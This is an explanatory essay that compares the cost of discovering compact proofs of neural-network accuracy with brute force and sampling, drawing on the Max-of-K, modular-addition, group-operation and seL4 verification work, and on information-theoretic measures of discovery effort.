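For a risk of one in a million and a margin of one percentage point, the required sample is 13.8/0.0002, or about 69,000 runs. If the network gets 99.92 per cent of the sample right, the procedure gives a lower bound of 98.92 per cent on its true accuracy, and it will produce a false bound at most once in a million uses.

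The formula for the sample size doesn't include the number of possible inputs, so 69,000 runs are enough for both Max-of-4 and the model that takes twenty numbers. On Max-of-4, that is about 0.4 per cent of brute force and would take roughly a third of a second at the speed Gross described. Each run takes longer on twenty numbers, but at the published count of about 2^28 FLOPs per run, the whole sample costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

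Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it holds for networks of any accuracy. For a network that is nearly always right, a direct calculation gives a tighter bound. In the earlier example of 512 right answers in a row, the direct calculation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 97.3 per cent, while Hoeffding's inequality gives only 88.4 per cent.

For sequences of five or more numbers, Gross and colleagues themselves estimated the networks' accuracy by importance sampling, which draws some kinds of input more often than others and corrects for this when averaging. They therefore compare their proofs for these longer sequences with estimated accuracies.

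Replacing B with the cost of sampling changes the break-even point dramatically. For sequences of twenty numbers, a team would have to verify about ten billion networks before the proof repaid $400,000 of discovery. For shorter sequences, the team would have to verify even more, because sampling costs less. Discovery is almost never worth its cost for anyone who wants to know a network's average accuracy and can accept a one-in-a-million risk of error.

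Sampling is much less effective at detecting rare failures, which Filan suggested as a reason to want proofs. If a network fails on one input in a million, a sample of 69,000 has only about a 7 per cent chance of containing such an input. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million, at the same level of risk, would take about 13.8 million correct answers in a row. Max-of-4 has only 16.8 million inputs, so running all of them would take little more work and would give the exact failure rate.

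A proof of 95 per cent accuracy doesn't exclude rare failures either, since it doesn't cover the other 5 per cent of inputs. But it identifies the inputs it does cover, and the network certainly gets those right, whatever mix of inputs it is later given and whoever chooses them. A sample only supports a claim about the distribution it came from. Gross told Filan that one could give more weight to some kinds of input without changing the proof strategy, though the bound might get much worse.

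The Max-of-4 networks, for example, copy the smallest numbers unreliably. A uniform sample of 69,000 sequences would contain only about eight made up entirely of these numbers, so a user whose data consisted mostly of small numbers could see an excellent test result and still get many wrong answers. Testing on the user's own kind of data would reveal the problem with little effort, as long as someone knew in advance what that data would look like. The case for doing the human work of finding a proof is strongest when nobody knows this, or when an opponent will be looking for failures.

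### What carries over to another task

So far, adaptation has taken almost no effort, but only on versions of a single task. Two later projects, both involving Gross, tried the approach on other tasks. Gross had feared that the methods for bounding errors might be specific to Max-of-K, but he told Filan that they turned out "exactly the same" in both projects. These methods limit how far a network's outputs can differ from those of a simplified version, and the calculation depends more on the architecture than on the task. Filan, who managed part of the research for one of the projects, remembered much of the work as tedious handling of matrix products and error terms. If that is right, a sizeable part of the work counted in D may need to be done only once.

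The interpretations of Max-of-K networks did not carry over to the networks that Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Those networks add two numbers on a clock face with 59 hours, and they have a layer of 512 neurons, which Max-of-K networks lack. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU. Because ReLU is applied between the weight matrices, a checker can't just multiply the matrices together.

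Earlier researchers had already worked out much of the algorithm. The network turns each number into an angle, averages the two angles and uses the neurons to double the average. But these researchers had confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every possible input, which is brute force. A compact proof required an explanation of how the neurons double the angle.

Yip and colleagues found one in the angles associated with each neuron. The angle on the output side is almost exactly twice the angle φ on the input side, and the values of φ are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Added together, the neurons' contributions approximate the integral

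∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(ω(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle. Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and ω is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one of the rectangles under the curve.

Yip and colleagues set aside the linear part of ReLU, which is simple to handle, and show that the slope of the remaining curve never exceeds 2. Within each rectangle, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to the point where the neuron samples it. Adding up these differences, plus an allowance for output angles that aren't exactly double, bounds the error for every a, b and c at once. The work is proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require going through the inputs.

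For the network they studied most closely, this proves an upper bound of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 0.03 to 0.05. A relative error below 1 shows that the interpretation captures something about one component of the network, but someone choosing a verification method would want a bound on the network's accuracy.

Reuse across seeds was also less complete than for Max-of-K. Of 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons, and another 27 had fewer than ten mismatches. Yip and colleagues calculated bounds for the 100, covering 358 combinations of network and frequency. In 82 per cent of these combinations, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median bound among them was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound. The other 51 networks would have needed further study, so the amount of work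 required to adapt the analysis to them is unknown and probably not small.

Brute force is hard to beat on this task because there are only 59², or 3,481, inputs. The size of the neuron layer implies that running the network on all of them takes under a billion operations. If this project also cost $400,000, the proof would have to replace brute force on more than 200 trillion networks to save that much, even if checking it cost nothing.

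A bigger clock would help offset the cost of discovery, but slowly. The number of input pairs grows with the square of the clock's size, and each pair has proportionally more possible answers, so the cost of brute force eventually grows with the cube. If the rest of the network stayed the same size, the clock would need about nine million hours for brute force on one network to cost $400,000. A tenfold error in D would change that size by a factor of about two. In Max-of-K, the same error moves the break-even sequence length by only half a number, because each added number multiplies the work so much. This insensitivity to D depends on sequences that can grow longer, so it doesn't extend to tasks with a fixed number of inputs.

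### When the proof fails on half the networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained accuracy bounds and running times for both compact proofs and brute force in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 networks to combine two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which gives 14,400 possible input pairs.

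Two published interpretations of these networks already existed, and they described different algorithms. Wu and colleagues turned one into a checker, which failed to prove a useful bound for any network. The interpretation correctly described individual neurons but did not specify how they work together, so the checker had to use the worst case for whatever was unspecified. The existing interpretation therefore saved less discovery work than one might expect.

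Their own interpretation adds the missing structure, in which groups of neurons represent a permutation by how it rearranges a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. In an idealised network built exactly this way, the right answer beats the runner-up by the same margin on every input, so a single run is enough to measure it.

The checker receives the real network's weights and a label for each neuron, builds the idealised network and measures its margin. It then bounds how far the two networks' outputs can differ. If the difference on an input is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right on that input too. Gross told Filan that essentially all of the proof deals with such differences. As with Max-of-4, a wrong interpretation can only weaken the bound.

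Checking took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for brute force. The average bound on accuracy was 50.4 per cent, but about half of the networks got a bound close to 100 per cent and most of the others got zero. For 45 of the 100 networks, the bound was at least 95 per cent.

Many failures had an identifiable cause. In some networks, a direction that should be the same for every neuron in a group differed between neurons. Others lacked some of the neurons the interpretation requires. In either case the symmetry argument fails, so the margin measured in one run no longer holds for all inputs. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average bound of 91.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues regard the zeros as useful, because failing to prove bounds showed them that they didn't yet understand those networks.

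For someone who just wants a guarantee, a failed check is a cost. After paying for it, they still have to run brute force. If q is the share of networks for which the proof is good enough, the condition becomes

D + N(A + V + (1 − q)B) < N·B, or N > D / (qB − A − V).

Now the method saves something only if q exceeds (A + V)/B. Suppose a bound of 95 per cent is good enough and nobody tries to adapt the proof to the networks on which it fails. Then q is 0.45, A is zero and the threshold is 0.75/2.20, or 0.34. q is above the threshold, but the average saving drops from 1.45 seconds per network to 0.24.

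At $3.39 an hour, saving 0.24 seconds is worth about two hundredths of a cent. If discovery cost $400,000, recovering that sum would take about 1.8 billion networks. Ignoring the failures would misleadingly lower the figure to about 290 million.

Larger groups of permutations would improve these odds. Wu and colleagues show that the computation needed for brute force grows with the cube of the number of permutations, while their checker's grows with the square. If we scale up the 2.20 seconds and keep the number of neurons fixed, brute force on one network would cost about $79,000 for permutations of eight objects and $57 million for nine. A single network would therefore be enough to recover the cost of discovery at nine objects, but not at eight, provided that the interpretation still held and the bounds stayed tight. The evidence for five objects gives limited support for those conditions,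 because the interpretation accounts for only about half of the five-object networks.

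## How could researchers' effort be measured?

The $400,000 for discovery in the examples above rests on a guess of two person-years. Replacing the guess with a measured figure would require a record of the work spent finding the proof. People who verify software, which means proving that a program does what its specification says, have kept such records for years. One of their best-documented projects is seL4.

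### What the seL4 team recorded

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a machine-checked proof that the C code of the seL4 microkernel always behaves as a formal specification requires. A microkernel is a kernel, the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, cut down to the essentials. The 8,700 lines of C took 2.2 person-years, including the design and a prototype in another language. The proof took about 20 person-years and fills 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle.

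Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools, libraries and research that weren't specific to seL4. The other 11 went into a proof with two stages. The team first took 8 person-years and 110,000 lines of proof to show that a detailed, executable specification agrees with a more abstract one. They then showed that the C code agrees with the detailed specification, in under 3 person-years and 55,000 lines. About 80 per cent of the labour in the first stage was on invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that hold before and after every operation. This is a little like interpreting a network, since people had to work out what is always true of the system before they could prove what they wanted.

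Published figures for the work on seL4, a formally verified kernel, range from 11 to 25 person-years, mostly because they include different things. Later papers often say that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post about misleading statistics in the field, objects that people wrote only 165,000 lines by hand and that the kernel's own proof took 11 person-years. Slides from NICTA (2010), the Australian research institute where much of the team worked, give 12 person-years for the verification, 10 for the frameworks and 25 in total. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, also gives a total of about 25 for design, documentation, implementation and verification. Shankar, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, uses 18.

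### Ways of recording the work

The most direct measure is a log of researchers' hours and tasks, kept as they work. It can separate the weeks spent interpreting a network from the weeks spent proving lemmas about softmax, but the team has to keep it from the start. The seL4 researchers couldn't later tell how much labour each of the kernel's functions had taken, because they had no record of which proofs each engineer was working on at a given time. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, suggest that new projects could track this. Logs still leave out ideas that come to someone on a walk, and they are easy to distort, since a team that wants its method to look efficient can record a month of failed interpretation as background reading.

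Payroll and grant totals are harder to misreport than time logs, and they include the meetings and dead ends that people forget to log. They show who was on the project and for how long, but not what anyone did. They also leave out students and volunteers whom the project doesn't pay, and a team can lower the total by moving a researcher onto another grant. Salaries differ between countries, so papers should report person-years as well as money spent.

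A going rate per line of code is not a reliable measure of researchers' effort. In 2009, Klein and colleagues cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for certifying software at a high security level. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $87 million, whereas the labour for its whole proof comes to about $4 million at $200,000 a person-year.

Repository histories take almost no effort to collect, and they show who changed each file, when and how often. Gross and colleagues, for example, have a public repository for the Max-of-K code. But these histories don't record conversations or work on paper, and the validity arguments for Max-of-4 are pen-and-paper mathematics. A year of failed attempts will also be missing if the team uploads only the version that worked. Generated text can easily inflate line counts, and the 200,000 lines for seL4 include some proofs that software wrote.

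To find out how much of the work failed, someone has to list the abandoned attempts too, and it is hard to decide what counts as one attempt. Of the 102 strategies for Max-of-4, 100 come from combining choices on three axes, with ten, five and two options. Somebody had to devise only those 17 options, and a program could then run all the combinations. A team can make its count larger by splitting attempts, or smaller by calling a failure an early draft. This would be harder if the team kept a dated list with hours beside each entry, starting before it knew what would work.

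The remaining possibility is a timed replication, in which a second team gets the task and the trained networks but not the published interpretation. In principle this is the best measure of discovery, because it shows how long competent people take when they start without the answer. In practice, anyone qualified to do it has probably read the paper. Timing a team that already knows the answer would only measure how long it takes to reproduce the proof, which could be much less than the time needed to discover it. Klein and colleagues forecast that a similar proof for a new kernel, using the same methods, would take 6 person-years instead of 11.

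One replication also gives only one sample of the effort needed, since another team might have the right idea in its first week. The organiser can get a low figure by choosing experts or a high one by choosing beginners. Replication may also take as much labour as the original discovery, so it is realistic only for small tasks, though Max-of-4 might be small enough.

For an ordinary project, the most useful record seems to be a time log that also lists abandoned attempts. Payroll records can serve as a check on the total hours.

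### Can the size of a proof stand in for hours?

If the team kept no log, the length of the finished proof could serve as a rough measure of effort. This works fairly well in software verification. In *Productivity for proof engineering*, Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) studied nine projects associated with the seL4 verification and found strong linear relationships between person-weeks of effort and lines of proof, both for whole projects and for individuals.

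In the 2017 paper by Klein and colleagues, the nine projects were six proofs and three specifications, and final size accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in effort. A second fit used 24 individual contributions and counted all the lines each person had changed, including lines that were later removed. It accounted for 93 per cent of the variation, but with a very different slope, so a rate of weeks per thousand lines depends on whether rewritten lines count. The second fit relied on the engineers' own reports of their effort, which makes it weaker evidence than its closeness suggests.

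The 2009 figures of 165,000 lines in 11 person-years work out to 15,000 lines per person-year, or about three and a half person-weeks per thousand lines. Shankar gives 3 to 4 weeks, but trusts such numbers only to within a factor of ten, because the number of lines varies wildly with the automation available. An automated prover can fill in steps that an Isabelle user might have to write out, though people still have to supply invariants and phrase theorems in a way the prover can handle.

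The number of lines in a proof is known only when the proof is finished, which is too late to help decide whether to start. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) therefore looked for something measurable earlier. They defined the size of a lemma's statement as the number of distinct definitions needed to state it, including those that the definitions themselves rely on. They defined the size of its proof as the number of lines in the proof and in the proofs of all the lemmas it depends on. The data covered 15,018 lemmas, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*. The lemmas came from four proofs about seL4 and two other large software projects in a public archive of Isabelle proofs.

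Within each project, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* explains this intuitively. Whether an invariant holds depends on how much of the system's state can affect the code and on how much other code can change that state, so the work of proving it grows with the product of the two.

The fitted curves appear in the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, by Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*. For the invariants of seL4's abstract specification, the curve is

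lines of proof = 0.04325x² − 4.399x + 100.4,

where x is the "idealised" statement size, which leaves out definitions that the proof never uses. The main theorem of that project has an x of 949. The formula gives about 34,900 lines, and the real proof has 32,214.

The same formula greatly overestimates the length of another proof about the same kernel, which shows that seL4 enforces its access controls. The main theorem of that proof has an x of 1,083, so the formula gives about 46,000 lines, but the proof has 8,116. Across the six projects, the coefficient of x² ranges from 0.006 to 4.1, so a curve fitted to one project is of little use for forecasting another without some data from the new project.

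Researchers also can't calculate x in advance, because they don't know which definitions a proof will use until it exists. The raw count is available in advance but fits less well. For a proof about the flow of information through seL4, it explains 15 per cent of the variation, compared with 73 per cent for x. When Blanchette and colleagues later checked the whole archive, which then held about 200 articles, the quadratic curve fitted well for only about 50. Klein and colleagues point out that software verification was strongly represented among the best fits.

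Even within software verification, size is a poor measure of effort unless we know what the proof establishes. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* gives the example of a sorting program. If we prove only that the output is in ascending order and has the right length, a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would also meet that specification. Proving that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input takes a longer specification and more work, even though the program is the same. For the same reason, labour figures for compact proofs should be reported with the bound that was proved.

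### Why shorter compact proofs may take more labour

The seL4 figures count lines that people mostly wrote, whereas the length of a compact proof counts operations that a machine performs, and there is no reason to expect human labour to be proportional to those operations. If it were, and the cubic proof for Max-of-4 took one person-year, brute force would have taken four million person-years, or about thirty thousand on the lower count of its operations, even though its validity argument is one line. The best sub-cubic proof is a sixteenth as long as the cubic proof and would have taken about three weeks, even though it relies much more on the interpretation.

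The text of a compact proof's validity argument corresponds to lines of Isabelle. From brute force to the cubic proof, this text grows from one line to a chain of lemmas, while the number of operations falls enormously. Labour probably increases with the length of the text. If so, the relation that Staples and colleagues found could hold for compact proofs too, and FLOPs would still rank the proofs in roughly the wrong order for labour. The link that Gross and colleagues found between shorter proofs, measured in FLOPs, and more understanding also suggests this, but it doesn't show how many hours the understanding took, and a good idea can come quickly.

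Fewer FLOPs don't reliably indicate more labour either. One sub-cubic strategy proves an accuracy of 0.702 with the mean+diff trick and 0.349 without it. Both versions take about 2^21 FLOPs, so the proof's length doesn't reflect whatever time the team spent inventing the trick. Another strategy replaces the attention scores with their dominant component. This adds interpretation and leaves fewer values unexplained (2^12 instead of 2^13), but the proof is longer, with a rounded FLOP count of 2^22, and its bound drops to 0.675.

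Statement size wouldn't help measure the effort of finding a compact proof. The brute-force and cubic proofs both establish that a given network's accuracy is at least some number. Both statements need the same definitions, so a forecast based on the statement would predict equal labour for both proofs. The seL4 team wanted any proof that Isabelle would accept, whereas someone looking for a compact proof also has to keep the checker's computation low, and that requirement isn't part of the theorem.

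Matichuk expects the quadratic relation to hold for ordinary software verification, where the thesis assumes that most of the work lies in carrying each property through the whole program rather than in solving hard problems. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state but went unproved for more than 350 years, so no general formula can predict the effort of a proof from its statement. Finding out how a network works seems closer to a hard problem. Bounding the error terms, which Filan remembered as tedious, seems closer to ordinary verification, so a count of lines might predict those hours quite well. A sensible forecast would estimate the two separately, with a much wider range for finding out how the network works.

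### Where should the account begin?

Every project builds on earlier work. Gross and colleagues, for instance, credit previous researchers with the path decomposition, which analyses a transformer's attention scores, copying and direct path separately. Without it, Gross and colleagues would have needed another way to break down their Max-of-4 network.

Someone deciding whether to start a new project should charge nothing for the path decomposition, as with any work already done. Matichuk follows the same convention and counts lemmas from existing libraries at zero cost when measuring a proof. (Old definitions still count toward the size of a new statement, since a complicated definition makes new proofs harder no matter who wrote it.)

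The inherited work does count when judging whether a whole line of research was worth the effort, but it should be divided among all the projects that use it. For example, the first seL4 proof took 20 person-years, including its tools. If nine other teams repeated it for new kernels at the forecast 6 person-years each, the ten proofs would take 74 person-years in total, an average of 7.4 each.

Researchers' training is harder to measure, since it could include everything back to school. A workable test is to count only the time a researcher would not have spent without the project. This excludes a doctorate but includes three months spent learning a proof assistant just to formalise one validity argument. Brute force also needs someone who can program, so counting general education only toward the compact proof would bias the comparison.

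The effort of finding a proof includes a project's own failed attempts. It doesn't include other people's failed projects, but those are evidence about a new project's chance of success. In the 1970s, a team at UCLA set out to verify a secure version of Unix. According to Klein and colleagues, it finished 90 per cent of its specifications and 20 per cent of its proofs in five person-years. A survey of completed verifications would omit this project and so understate the risk of failure. The UCLA team still learned that invariants account for most of the effort, which the seL4 team later confirmed.

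Researchers should also keep recording their hours after the proof is finished. Adding one simple function to the seL4 kernel took a day of design and programming and less than a week of work on the proof. Another change, to how programs reply to one another, touched less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17 per cent of the original proof effort, because it broke assumptions that proofs throughout the kernel relied on. A compact proof could need similar rework if a new network violates an assumption that many of the lemmas share. Researchers should therefore record adaptation hours separately for each new kind of network.

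### A reporting form for Max-of-4

Jeffery, Staples and colleagues (2015) list basic metrics and data sources for studying productivity in formal methods. A form for recording the effort behind a compact proof can be much shorter than their list. In the form below, "estimable" means someone could make a rough estimate from the team's memory, the repository or the reported results, and "unknown" means there is no firm basis for one.

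| Entry | Max-of-4 study | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Average proved accuracy of 0.9531 over 151 networks (cubic proof) | Published |
| Checking cost | About 2^25 FLOPs per network | Published |
| Machine time | Under 1,000 CPU-hours for all experiments | Published |
| People | Eight authors | Published |
| Dates of the work | Paper public from June 2024; start date from the repository or the team | Estimable |
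| Total labour | Two person-years assumed above | Estimable |
| Labour by task | Hours on interpretation, validity arguments and code | Unknown |
| Strategies reported | Brute force, cubic, and 100 combinations of 17 options | Published |
| Attempts abandoned | Number, and hours spent on each | Unknown |
| Inherited methods | Path decomposition and standard interpretability techniques; no charge | Published |
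| Project-specific training | Hours spent learning things only this project needed | Unknown |
| Adaptation to new seeds | Close to zero for the 150 networks not studied by hand | Estimable |
| Adaptation to other versions of the task | Hours spent on the 604 further networks | Estimable |
| Independent replication | Hours a second team would need | Unknown |

The entry for total labour should be a range, because estimates can be wrong by nearly a factor of two even for ordinary programming, where far more data exists. SLOCCount, a program that estimates labour from the size of the code, put the seL4 kernel at 4 person-years, but the real figure was 2.2. For Max-of-4, a reasonable range would be 0.5 to 5 person-years. This is narrow enough to use, since the break-even length barely depends on the labour figure.

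## Can discovery effort be expressed in bits or computing steps?

The hours needed to find a proof depend on who does the work. An expert might find the cubic proof for Max-of-4 in six months, while a beginner might need five years to find the same proof. A measure that depended only on the proof and the network would be the same for both. Information theory offers some candidates, because it can measure how much information a newcomer would need to skip the search.

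Picking one of N equally likely options conveys log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The 100 sub-cubic strategies combine ten, five and two options, so naming the best one conveys

log₂ 10 + log₂ 5 + log₂ 2 ≈ 3.3 + 2.3 + 1 = 6.6 bits,

which is less than a single character of text takes up on most computers. Someone who has those 6.6 bits can skip running the other 99 strategies. But the bits are useful only to someone who already has the list of options. Whether to use the mean+diff trick, for example, is a one-bit question once somebody has thought of the trick. The doubled angles that Yip and colleagues found in modular addition are another case. Picking "twice" from the multiples one to eight conveys three bits, yet earlier researchers' account of the algorithm lacked this explanation.

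Counting bits can also overprice a choice. The network that Gross and colleagues studied by hand has the random seed 613947648. This takes 30 bits to write down, over four times as many as the choice of strategy, and nobody had to think about it. Even 30 bits may be too many, because the team's software derived the seed from the number 123, which takes only seven. (A computer that didn't already have the derivation rule would need that too.)

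### Adding running time to length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Used as a measure of discovery effort, it makes almost every proof look easy to find. A short program can test all strings in order of length and print the first one that is a valid proof of a given theorem. Apart from the statement of the theorem, this program is the same length for a hard theorem as for an easy one, although for a hard theorem it might run for longer than the age of the universe.

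Leonid Levin's version, Kt, charges for the running time as well. In the form given in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), the definition is

Kt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : U(p) prints x in at most t steps }.

Here x is the string, p is a program of |p| bits, t is a number of steps and U is a fixed general-purpose computer. The minimum is over all programs p and running times t.

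Suppose x is the text of a checker, 10,000 bits long. One program of 300 bits finds it by searching for 2^40 steps, for a total of 300 + 40 = 340. Another contains a 15-bit hint that cuts the search to 2^20 steps, for a total of 315 + 20 = 335. Printing x directly takes little time but needs a program of more than 10,000 bits. If no other program does better, Kt(x) is 335.

Trading one bit of length for one doubling of time matches a procedure called universal search, also due to Levin. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes universal search as running all programs in parallel, giving each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the computing time, and testing every output until one passes. If p finds a solution, the total time is at most 2^|p| times what it takes to run p and verify its answer. Ignoring verification, the example takes 2^340 steps without the hint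 and 2^335 with it, because guessing the hint makes the search 2^15 times longer but using it makes the search 2^20 times shorter. Kt is therefore the logarithm of universal search's running time, as *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, points out.

A short hint can take years to find partly because ideas can be slow to test. If someone has a list of 100 ideas and can test each in a minute, finding the right one takes less than two hours. But testing an idea about a network may mean spending three months trying to turn it into a proof, and 100 such tests would take 25 years. Often there is no list, because nobody has yet thought of the terms in which the hint would be short. Kt measures neither difficulty, because a program can print a seven-bit hint without searching for it. The hint's Kt is therefore about seven bits plus a small overhead, however long the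 hint took to find.

Blind search is a poor model of research. Universal search would take 2^335 steps, which is 2^187 times as many as brute force on sequences of twenty numbers, and even that brute force is infeasible. Some refinements avoid the factor 2^|p|. In *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), the factor grows only with the square of the length of a proof that a program is correct and fast. But such methods have to search for that proof, and finding proofs is the work we want to measure.

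Practical versions of universal search reuse subroutines from earlier, simpler problems. Researchers do the same, so the measured effort again depends on experience. Kt has a conditional form that allows for this, Kt(x | y), which gives the program background information y without counting it. Someone has to decide what belongs in y. Including the path decomposition would lower the figure for the Max-of-4 proofs, just as excluding earlier researchers' time lowers the total in a time log.

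### Logical depth

Logical depth was meant to measure something close to discovery effort. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett describes it as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's history. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes the idea behind logical depth, that a message is valuable when its sender has done mathematical or other work that the receiver doesn't have to repeat.

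A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest description is the sequence itself, which takes little time to print. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because the obvious short program has to compute pi and throw away the first million digits, but nobody has proved that a quicker short program doesn't exist.

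*Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) defines a string's depth as the time needed to produce it with a program at most b bits longer than the shortest. If the shortest possible program in the example above is 300 bits long, the depth is 2^40 steps for any b up to 14. At b = 15 the program with the hint qualifies, and the depth drops to 2^20. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) prove for a closely related definition that, for some sequences of strings, raising b by one bit reduces the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. Computational depth, a related measure, is the number of extra bits a program needs to produce the string within a fixed time. In the example, it is 15 at a limit of 2^20 steps, because a program that fast must be 15 bits longer than the shortest.

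Logical depth, though, measures the time it takes to get from a short description to an object, which is the wrong direction for interpretability. Researchers start with the object, a set of weights, and look for the description. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a blog post about logical depth, calls an object "cryptic" if it is hard to find a near-shortest program for it. Encryption provides the clearest examples, since a message can be quick to read with the key and practically unreadable without it. Some networks may also be cryptic, with a short explanation that is very hard to extract.

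The same post defines what it means for one object to be deep relative to another. A proof is deep relative to a network's weights if every near-shortest program that computes the proof from the weights is slow. Of these definitions, this one comes closest to measuring discovery effort.

Nobody can calculate it for a real proof. To show that a program is the shortest for a given string, we would have to rule out every shorter one. Some of those will still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. Bennett notes that for this reason neither depth nor Kolmogorov complexity is effectively computable. Kt avoids this problem because any program that runs long enough exceeds the best total found so far and can be ruled out. But confirming a value of 335 would mean running every program that could achieve a lower total, which takes about as long as universal search.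 In practice, we could only write a program that prints the proof and use its total as an upper bound, which would mostly reflect the length of the text.

The choice of computer also matters more for short strings. In the discussion printed with the paper, Bennett said that messages typically need to be longer than a few thousand bits for depth to be reasonably robust. A 6.6-bit choice or a 15-bit hint is far below that. Another participant asked about an operating system that prints the human genome whenever someone presses H. Bennett replied that a computer with the genome built in could not fairly be called simple. An experienced interpretability researcher is somewhat like that computer, because a colleague can convey a great deal to them just by saying "try the path decomposition."

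### Short proofs can be hard to find

Even without a measure of effort, we have reason to think that a short proof isn't always fairly quick to find. *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) shows this for resolution, a simple proof system behind most modern programs for solving logic puzzles. The result assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

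Resolution is a method for proving that a set of conditions on true-or-false variables can't all hold. Its main rule combines a condition containing a variable with one containing that variable's negation. For example, "A or B" and "not-A or B" together give B. If "not-B" is also given, combining it with B gives a contradiction, which completes the proof. The proof has five lines, counting the three given conditions.

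As with neural networks, a brute-force proof always exists. It checks every combination of values and has 2^(n+1) − 1 lines for n variables. An input to Max-of-4 takes 24 bits, and a brute-force proof with 24 variables would have about 34 million lines.

The set of conditions has size r, and its shortest resolution proof has length s. If P ≠ NP, no procedure can always find a proof in time polynomial in r + s. Even estimating s is hard. Atserias and Müller construct sets of conditions that either have a proof of fewer than r^c lines or have none shorter than 2^(r^(1/d)), with c as close to 1 and d as close to 2 as we like. For r = 10,000, the limiting values give roughly 10,000 lines in one case and at least 2^100 in the other. A polynomial-time method for telling the two cases apart would show that P = NP.

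The construction is a good example of a hint that is hard to find. Each set of conditions is built from another puzzle, F, and amounts to the claim that F has a refutation of a certain length. If F has a solution, the claim is false, and we can use the solution to disprove it. We go through the supposed refutation line by line, using the solution to find something true in each line, until we reach the last line, which is empty and so can't contain anything true. Writing this short proof is routine if we have the solution as a hint, which takes one bit per variable, but finding the proof without it can be as hard as solving F.

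If proofs about networks behave similarly, no general formula can convert the length of a compact proof into the effort needed to find it. A team that fails to find a compact proof also hasn't shown that none exists. But Atserias and Müller's result is about worst cases that they construct deliberately, so it doesn't show that proofs about trained networks are hard to find. Training may tend to produce networks with more helpful structure. The result also describes how the work grows as problems get larger, so it sets no minimum for a particular network with 8,320 weights.

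Compact proofs also use ordinary mathematics, which is much more expressive than resolution. Atserias and Müller cite similar results for some stronger systems, but these depend on cryptographic assumptions, such as the security of RSA encryption. Even for resolution, some search methods do better than brute force when a reasonably short proof exists.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has a way of scoring explanations in bits that people can apply by hand to small examples. It is meant for heuristic explanations, which assume that parts of a system are unrelated unless someone points out a connection. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, for instance, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the score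 is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the things in it that just happened to work out, or its free parameters. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is once we accept the explanation. An event with probability P contributes log₂(1/P) bits of surprise.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit that has eight true-or-false inputs. It has two halves, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates with some NOT gates in between. Both halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look randomly arranged, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

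| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each TRUE output counts as one bit, because it could just as easily have been FALSE. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so knowing that the gate is an OR reduces the count to log₂(4/3) bits per TRUE output. Noticing that the gate is an OR and not an AND adds one bit.

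The pattern of NOT gates covers 15 pairs of corresponding connections and takes 15 bits. In eight pairs exactly one connection has a NOT gate, and in the other seven either both have one or neither does. This gives the outputs of the two halves a slight tendency to disagree and raises the chance of TRUE to 0.78125. The last step takes seven bits, one for each pair of AND and OR gates. It makes one half the negation of the other by De Morgan's laws. For example, "not (A and B)" means the same as "not-A or not-B". One of the two halves must therefore be true, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

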